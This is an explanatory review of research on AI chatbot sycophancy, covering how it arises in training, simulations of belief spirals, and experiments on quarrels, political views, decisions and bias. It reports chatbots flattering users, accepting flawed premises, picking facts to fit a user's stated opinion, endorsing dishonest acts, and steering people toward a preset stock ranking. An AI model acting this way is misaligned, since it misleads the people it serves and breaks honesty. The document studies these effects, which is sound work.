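Suppose the manager wrongly tells a chatbot that the reliable supplier has never missed a delivery. If the chatbot goes along with this, it has agreed with a false claim. If it tells her that her plan shows excellent judgement, it has praised her. If she asks which of the two suppliers to sign with this week, and it compares them without asking why she has to sign this week, it has accepted her frame. That last reply may contain no errors or compliments, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

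Early research concentrated on false claims and praise. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they really weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more favourable feedback on an argument if the user said they liked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the real poet when asked directly. This is close to accepting a frame, because the user asked about the poem and took the poet for granted.

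Cheng, Yu and colleagues (*ELEPHANT*, 2026) directly measured whether models accept a person's assumptions. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, mostly about personal problems, that people had also answered. GPT-4o judged every reply, from both models and people, and agreed with human experts at least 83% of the time.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
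| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

People also accepted the framing most of the time, and often they should. Someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby doesn't need to hear that friends may not be the answer. The 28-point gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the models' 88% acceptance rate. But using the gap to measure how much models over-accept assumes that people who answer strangers online question assumptions about as often as they should.

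Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 3,777 statements from an advice forum that rested on a doubtful assumption. One person wrote that constantly improving himself was the reason he had never had a successful relationship. One Llama model called this a "fascinating and introspective observation", while another pointed out that there might be other reasons. On average, the models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often (78%) and GPT-5 most often (95%), although GPT-5 was one of the better models on ordinary requests for advice. This test had no human replies for comparison.

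A further test had models judge both sides of 1,591 personal conflicts, so it didn't depend on knowing how often a good adviser would object. Forum users had sided with the person who posted each story, and GPT-4o rewrote it from the other person's point of view. In 48% of pairs, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for the smallest Llama model. When the models answered freely, they accepted both people's framing in 76% of pairs.

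The ELEPHANT tests ran between March and September 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. The setting may also affect the results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that companies commonly tune their consumer chat apps for warmth and rapport, so people using those apps may get different answers than researchers do through a programming interface.

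A model that shows one of the three kinds of agreement doesn't always show the others. Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4o highly sycophantic and Gemini the least sycophantic, while an earlier study that tested agreement with factual errors found the reverse. A model that resists false claims may therefore still accept a user's flawed framing of a problem.

### How training can reward agreement

A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pre-training), then to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Many developers next train it on people's preferences, and researchers have usually blamed this stage for sycophancy.

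In classic preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which response people would choose. The chatbot then produces many responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of response that score highly. If raters slightly favour responses that agree with the user, the preference model can learn to score agreement highly, and the chatbot can learn to agree.

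Sharma and colleagues looked for this tilt in 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or well written the responses were. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which response people preferred. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

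When a user is mistaken, whether a preference model favors correction or agreement depends partly on how well each response is written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts.

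Even so, using this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its training went on. But when the researchers generated up to 32 responses from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, those responses repeated users' mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Some sycophancy was already present before preference training started.

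A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), re-examined three sets of preference data and found that people chose somewhat more validating responses on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In those cases, raters who reward agreement aren't teaching the chatbot to flatter.

Cheng and colleagues found that in datasets containing requests for advice, 38% of the preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred responses were also more indirect, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, either in these datasets or in 10,000 further pairs from the Anthropic data. Raters' choices can therefore help explain why chatbots validate people, but not why they accept people's framing. At most, preference training fails to correct that tendency, because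 raters didn't favor responses that questioned the framing either.

### Where frame acceptance begins

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined when sycophancy appears during training, using three small models whose developers, unlike most companies, release copies from each stage. It tested each copy for giving up correct answers under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and the behaviours covered by ELEPHANT. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

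Validation and frame acceptance developed largely at different stages of training. Among coherent responses to requests for advice, the models validated the user 37% to 47% of the time after pre-training and 65% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning, so they seem to have learned much of this from the example conversations. But they accepted the forum users' doubtful assumptions 77% to 86% of the time before any fine-tuning, and the finished models did so only slightly more often (84% to 89%). In one model, preference training reduced frame acceptance from 88% to 70% in cases where forum users had blamed the poster.

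A likely reason is that pre-trained models continue text plausibly, and in ordinary writing, the text after a statement usually takes it for granted. People's own replies, for example, accepted the framing 60% of the time. If this explanation is right, frame acceptance doesn't require a tendency to please, and removing flattery from a chatbot would leave much of it in place. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues had little success training one model specifically to question frames, although similar training greatly reduced validation. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better, reducing its acceptance of doubtful assumptions from 84% to 21%.

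Yang and colleagues studied models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their findings may not apply to the large commercial models that most people use. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations used to train the small ones, so human ratings may have influenced the small models indirectly. Whichever stage is responsible, training choices probably matter, because models from the same company can differ a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues showed models both sides of a conflict, OpenAI's GPT-4o told both people that they weren't in the wrong in 40% of pairs, compared with 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

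### Why fitting examples mislead a rational person

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths argue that a careful person can't escape the problem just by judging the chatbot's evidence on its merits. In their model, a person forms a guess about how the world works and tells an AI, which replies with an example. The person reasons perfectly but assumes that the example came from the world, when the AI actually drew it from examples that the guess predicts.

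Suppose a hidden rule determines which triplets of numbers are allowed, as in Wason's 2-4-6 task. The person considers two possible rules. The narrow one allows 10 triplets, while the broad one, which is the true rule, allows 100, including those 10. She thinks the odds are 1 to 4 in favour of the narrow rule, or a 20% chance, but mentions it to the AI as her guess. The AI replies with a triplet that fits. She updates like this:

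new odds = old odds × (chance of this triplet under the narrow rule / chance under the broad rule)

Each allowed triplet has a 1/10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1/100 chance under the broad rule, so each triplet that fits her guess multiplies the odds in its favor by 10. After three of them, the odds are 1/4 × 1,000, or 250 to 1, and she is 99.6% sure of a false rule. If the AI had drawn from the true rule, all three triplets would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting her guess. The first one that didn't fit would have shown her she was wrong.

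The example relies on several assumptions:

- She considers only these two rules, and one of them is true.
- Each rule produces all its triplets equally often, and each triplet is a fresh draw.
- The AI draws only from the rule she named.
- She believes that the AI draws from the true rule and ignores her guess.

The last assumption causes most of her error. If she knew that the AI would offer a fitting triplet whichever rule was true, she would multiply the odds by 1 and still think the narrow rule had a 20% chance. She can make this mistake without confirmation bias because the AI chooses the triplets, whereas people in Wason's original task misled themselves by choosing which ones to test.

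Batista and Griffiths also prove that people who share their guesses with such an AI get no closer to the truth on average. For example, if 100 people each give the narrow rule a 20% chance, 20 of them might name it as their guess while 80 name the broad rule. After the AI gives each person one triplet, all 20 who guessed the narrow rule and about 8 of the others will have seen a triplet that fits it. These 28 become 71% confident in the narrow rule and the other 72 rule it out, so average confidence in the narrow rule is still 20%. If the AI had ignored the guesses and drawn triplets from the true rule, only about 10 people would have seen one that fit the narrow rule, and average confidence in it would have dropped to 7%.

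### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, with GPT-5.1 providing new sets. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AI then gave them a new set, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The researchers varied the AI's instructions.

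| How the AI chose triplets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random triplets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random triplets found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified model. They also became much less confident, appropriately, since most of them were still wrong. Among people who never found the rule, those whose AI confirmed their guesses became 10.5 points more confident, while those whose AI contradicted them became 15.8 points less confident.

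Another group used an AI that was told to praise them and make them feel clever, but not told which triplets to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified model. This fits the idea that the choice of examples can do harm without any flattery.

The other differences in discovery are less certain. The gap between confirming and contradicting triplets could easily be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths describe the unmodified model as equivalent to the one told to confirm, but their test counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a wide margin when only 5.9% of people succeeded. The size of the drop in confidence among people who saw random triplets is also uncertain, because 16% of them left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed.

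It's also unclear why the unmodified model offered fitting triplets. It may have learned from human ratings to agree, or it may have treated a guess as a request for more examples of the same pattern. These causes might need different remedies, even though the effect on the user would be the same. Nobody in the experiment worked with another person, and a friend who heard "numbers going up by two" might also have offered 8-10-12, so the results don't show that an AI is worse than human company. A number puzzle also has little in common with a decision in which people have strong prior beliefs and can look things up.

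### Can a user who knows about it correct for it?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, study what happens over a long conversation. They wanted to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for weeks. Their study is a simulation with no human participants. A user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, starts at 50%, and repeats four steps:

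1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false.
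4. She updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, even if she later recovered. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were reliably more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and they happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. The sycophantic replies simply supported the user's latest statement, so a few early statements in one direction brought supporting claims, which made further statements in that direction more likely.

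Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a sycophantic chatbot could still choose which true fact to report. In the model, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports the false answer, so a sycophantic chatbot can report a supporting fact that often when the user wants one. An impartial chatbot would report one 40% of the time. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5, so hearing 12 more facts for it than against it raises her confidence in it from 50% to over 99%. Once she is nearly certain of the false answer, the facts she hears will on balance support it if more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Below that level, they will tend to weaken her belief.

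Chandra and colleagues estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. They base this on tests in which a user pushed for a different answer, so the rate in ordinary conversation could be much lower.

They then simulated a user who knew how sycophantic replies worked and had to infer how common they were. She had far fewer spirals than the unsuspecting user. If the chatbot could make things up, her risk was above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined at higher rates because the pattern became obvious. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect in a truthful chatbot, since selected facts leave fewer signs than invented ones, and her risk was above the baseline whenever at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic.

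The remaining risk must be small on average, though. If a user starts out 50% sure of the false answer and correctly understands how the chatbot works, rational updating limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it to about 1%. This limit averages over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so the risk can be higher at some levels. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use a product.

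Chandra and colleagues also argue that ordinary people can't be expected to do better than an ideal reasoner. This is more convincing for the informed user than for the unsuspecting one, who reasons perfectly from a false belief about her source. A real person who pays little attention to the chatbot, or asks a doctor, could easily do better than her. But real users know much less than the informed user about how a chatbot selects its replies. The paper mentions two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

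A user who corrects perfectly for a chatbot's sycophancy still lacks the evidence it left out. When most replies were sycophantic, the informed user learned to discount them and stayed close to 50%, so she usually avoided the false belief but didn't find out whether vaccines were safe. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI picked its triplets to fit her guess can ignore them, but she still needs triplets picked without regard to it.

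## Does an agreeable chatbot push people further the way they already lean?

An ordinary chatbot usually doesn't push people further the way they already lean, at least in short conversations about well-defined decisions. In the largest experiment, people who used a chatbot made less extreme choices than people who decided alone, even though it mostly gave them arguments for their own side. Other experiments seem to show the opposite, largely because they compared a chatbot that agrees with one that disagrees.

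### Quarrels and who was in the right

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a side. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models did so "48% more", which seems to mean 48 percentage points more, or about 87% of the time, because its chart plots the difference from the 39% baseline.

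The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 personal conflicts where forum users had blamed the writer. When people described harmful or dishonest behaviour, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of them, with 1,604 people. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined having written one of four forum posts about a conflict. The forum had sided against the writer in all four, and participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table gives the difference, on seven-point scales, between people whose AI agreed with them and people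 whose AI disagreed.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The labels in the second experiment made no detectable difference to these effects, so agreement seems to sway people about equally whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. The models, however, agree far more often than people do.

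These experiments can't show whether the agreeable AI made people more self-righteous than they would have been with no AI. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. After the live chats, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average with the agreeable version and 4.2 with the critical one. That whole gap could come from the agreeable version raising ratings, from the critical version lowering them, or from some of each.

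Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version of the chatbot, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval. A group that never talked to an AI would have avoided that problem. The live experiment also can't show which version left people with the more accurate view, because nobody judged who was really at fault. The critical version had instructions to find fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong.

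### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political views, including views on gun control and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

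Conlon and Schwardmann's more recent *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) summarises the same experiments as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Attitudes sometimes shifted, but only with models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. The experiments therefore show that a company could shift people's opinions by making its chatbot more agreeable, but not that ordinary chatbots already do this. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the study was still a preprint without peer review when the article appeared.

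Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with the rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where examples chosen to fit a person's guess could mislead them without any praise.

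### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether an ordinary chatbot polarises decisions, with 1,510 American participants. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, 24 of which had real money at stake. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimated a household's tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier economics study, which limited their freedom to pick ones that favoured a particular result.

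Each decision had three steps:

1. The participant read the task and said which of two directions they were leaning, such as sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. They then went straight to the decision, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Chance determined which.
3. They made their final choice and said how certain they were of it.

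Participants chatted for up to four minutes with either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. They could edit the opening message, but it normally told the chatbot which way they were leaning, which should make it easy for the chatbot to be sycophantic.

The standard chatbot was indeed sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and its language was more agreeable than disagreeable in every task. To see what this did to people's choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned "up" (towards sending more money, for instance) with people who leaned "down". They defined polarisation as the gap between the two groups' average choices:

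change in the gap = chatbot's effect on people leaning up − chatbot's effect on people leaning down

The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat.

| Chatbot | Share of arguments supporting the person | Effect on people leaning up | Effect on people leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

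Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The standard chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth, because both groups moved towards the middle. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat (p = 0.34), and an increase of more than about 0.04 is outside the margin of error.

The standard chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was statistically significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. Only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed signs of polarisation (p = 0.054), and one such result among 30 could easily be chance. The average effect didn't differ reliably between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference.

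Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise choices. Only 10% expected it to bring choices closer together by as much as it did. More agreement from the chatbot produced less moderation. Most of the researchers who predicted depolarisation had expected the reverse, because they thought agreement would backfire, for example by making people suspicious.

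The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high because three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices. Someone leaning towards yes can only stay there or switch to no, so anything that makes such choices more random will bring the two groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead used how certain people were about these choices, the average reduction in the gap fell to 0.13 (from 0.21 in a comparable analysis). The chats also didn't reliably change how confident the two groups were that the right answer lay on their own side. People seem to have given less extreme answers without necessarily doubting which side was right.

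### How can an agreeable chatbot moderate people?

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbot gives along with its flattery. More than a third of the standard chatbot's arguments still went against the person's leaning, and the person was less likely to have considered those arguments. Suppose the manager already has four reasons to prefer the reliable supplier. A fifth changes little, but if the chatbot also mentions that this supplier charges heavily for late changes to an order, she may decide to sign for one year instead of three.

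Some evidence supports this. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. A chatbot that only added noise to people's decisions would have increased their errors.

Some of the difference between people who chatted and people who didn't could also come from the extra time the chat gave them to think. People who didn't chat went straight to their final decision, and no group spent the same three minutes thinking without an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation because the effect depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer, but both findings are compatible with extra time causing part of the moderation. Time can't explain why the standard chatbot moderated people more than the sycophantic one, since both involved a chat.

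Moderation also isn't an improvement when there is no correct answer, such as when people decide how much to give a stranger. The two groups may have moved closer because they heard some of the same arguments from the same source, much as a shared AI can make different people's ideas more alike.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison group accounts for much of the disagreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the standard one, but about as far apart as people who used no chatbot. Without the no-chatbot group, the main result would have been the 0.18 difference, which would have looked like evidence that sycophancy polarises people. In one sense it does, because agreement weakens the moderating effect of advice.

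Cheng and colleagues compared only agreement with opposition, which helps explain why their effects look so large.

On present evidence, it matters less whether researchers measure attitudes or paid choices. Conlon and Schwardmann included unpaid judgements, such as the one about inflation policy, and found that the standard chatbot did not polarise people on average in any type of task. Standard models also left political attitudes unchanged in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. But a hypothetical inflation policy is very different from abortion or gun control, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a chatbot's agreement may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

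Personal conflicts may also differ because the chatbot knows less about them. In the structured tasks, it received a fair description of the decision and could point out things the person had missed. Someone who complains about a flatmate gives only their own side, and the chatbot has no independent way to learn the flatmate's. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If new information is what moderates people, the chatbot has little to offer in a quarrel, and it also has a strong tendency to agree. This explanation is still a guess, but it could be tested by repeating the live-chat experiment with an ordinary chatbot and a group that doesn't chat.

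Across tasks and chatbots, Conlon and Schwardmann found that each additional percentage point of arguments supporting the way a person already leaned weakened the chatbot's moderating effect by about 0.01 standard deviations. If that relationship stayed linear, a chatbot would begin to polarise people once roughly 80% of its arguments were supportive, compared with 62% for the standard chatbot. As in the political experiments, the arguments people heard mattered most. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreeable language did, and flattery predicted it least well.

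Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's standard chatbot, and none matched the more sycophantic version. The models showed no reliable trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. The standard chatbot moderated people who used AI at least weekly more than people who used it less. This counts against the worry that heavy users are the most vulnerable.

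All of this evidence comes from brief conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't rule out the long spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, because such spirals have little chance to develop in a three-minute chat of about nine messages.

### Surer after agreement

An AI can make people more confident without changing their choice. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people who diagnosed imaginary patients. Participants read a list of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, and answered again.

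They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but barely moved when it disagreed. (The researchers also compared a human-like voice with a machine-like one, which made no detectable difference.)

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this pattern as confirmation bias, but a reasonable person could show it too. Suppose someone is 60% sure of her diagnosis and thinks each of the other two has a 20% chance. She consults an AI that is right 70% of the time, divides its errors evenly between the wrong answers and doesn't know her view. If it agrees with her, the chance that she is right becomes:

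(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.875

Her confidence should therefore rise from 60% to about 88%. If the AI names one of the other diagnoses instead, that diagnosis has a 54% chance of being right and her original one has 35%. She should switch, and her confidence should be only slightly lower than before. So it can be sensible for confidence to rise a lot after agreement and change little after disagreement.

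The AI's agreement should count for less if it knows her view and tends to repeat it. If it echoes her half the time regardless of the symptoms, and otherwise answers as before, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 69%. If it always echoes her, her confidence should stay at 60%. She will be too confident if she treats an echo as an independent opinion. In the experiment, the researchers had decided whether the recording would agree, so its agreement carried no information about the diagnosis, and anyone who took it for a real second opinion became too confident. But the study didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so it can't show how often people became surer of a wrong answer.

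Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides a better check, because some of its tasks had correct answers. The standard chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in those tasks and by 0.12 in matters of preference. Some of the extra certainty in the tasks with correct answers was justified, because people also became more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but seemed to improve accuracy less, although that difference wasn't always statistically reliable. An agreeable chatbot can therefore leave people overconfident even when it doesn't make their choices more extreme.

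### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

Researchers disagree about whether users reward sycophancy, but two studies found that they do. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to return to it for similar questions (by about 13% in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage). Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to make their chatbots less sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that they would have trouble noticing advice slanted in their favour.

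Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that participants preferred a more agreeable chatbot. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the standard one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also slightly less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though that difference could be due to chance. When participants could say which tasks they wanted AI help with, they asked for it more often on tasks with a correct answer and less often on moral decisions.

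*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile these results because it tested critical, ordinary and sycophantic chatbots in the same study. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

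In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. In another study, 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version reliably higher than the ordinary one.

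Together, the experiments suggest that people rate a chatbot lower for contradicting them but no higher for being more agreeable than chatbots already are. If so, companies would have little commercial reason to add flattery but would risk complaints if they made their chatbots more critical. However, ratings collected straight after a chat may not predict which product people keep using, especially if they later discover that the agreeable one was wrong.

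The four versions didn't differ reliably in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest effect. But people who discussed policy with the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who used the ordinary one.

Users' ratings of an AI are also a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance. When it tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. With tailored arguments, people also reported feeling more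 influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

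## Do people absorb more bias from an AI's answers than from other people's?

People absorbed more bias from an AI's answers than from other people's in the main experiment that compared the two. The AI's answers were more biased, and participants also yielded more readily to answers they believed came from an AI. The AI gave the same answer whatever the participant thought, so people were picking up its bias rather than hearing their own repeated by a sycophantic AI.

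### How a small bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared the influence of AI answers and other people's answers in three linked stages. First, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of three percentage points.

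The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad, it classified 65% of them as "more sad".

Finally, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and another 300 with the network's help. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and decided whether to change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's matter most. Those answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% when they worked alone. The rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

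These people leaned slightly towards "more sad" at the start of the solo trials (52%), but after practice they had almost no bias left for the network to amplify. The network brought the bias back and made it much larger.

In the human version of the chain, people took the network's place. They saw 100 of the original answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw these answers in the same way that others had seen the network's. Their own rate of "more sad" answers went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

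### Why the network exaggerated the bias

A network learns to predict its training answers, and when those answers are erratic, a bias can be one of the few dependable things about them. Suppose people had answered by flipping a coin that came up "more sad" 53% of the time. The faces would then be useless for predicting the answers. A network that always said "more sad" would match 53% of them, while one that said it 53% of the time at random would match slightly fewer:

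0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502

The better predictor has therefore turned a three-point bias into a 50-point one. If people had judged the faces almost perfectly, the network would have gained very little by exaggerating their bias, because it could have predicted nearly all their answers from the faces alone.

Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on different sets of answers.

| Training answers | Correct | Bias in training answers | Bias of the trained network |
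|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's real answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last three sets had the same bias, so the results differed because of how noisy the answers were. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto find that, for trained models in general, amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A network that answered "more sad" only as often as people did would have passed on their bias without enlarging it. So an AI won't necessarily multiply the biases in its data by five.

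### What the label explains

Two more groups of 50 saw answers with the wrong label. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Real source | Label | Changed answer after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
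| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not reliable) |

Little of the switching came from people simply reconsidering. In a separate test, people who could change their answer without seeing anyone else's did so only 4% of the time.

Labelling answers as AI raised the share of answers people changed by 18 percentage points, averaged over both sources, while answers that really came from the AI raised it by only three. But the source mattered more for the bias in people's own first answers. Real AI answers added about 3.5 points of bias and the AI label about two. The label's average effect on bias wasn't statistically reliable, although bias grew faster under it as the trials went on. People who saw human answers labelled as AI switched about as often as people who saw the real AI, but picked up less than half as much bias, presumably because those answers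 contained less of it.

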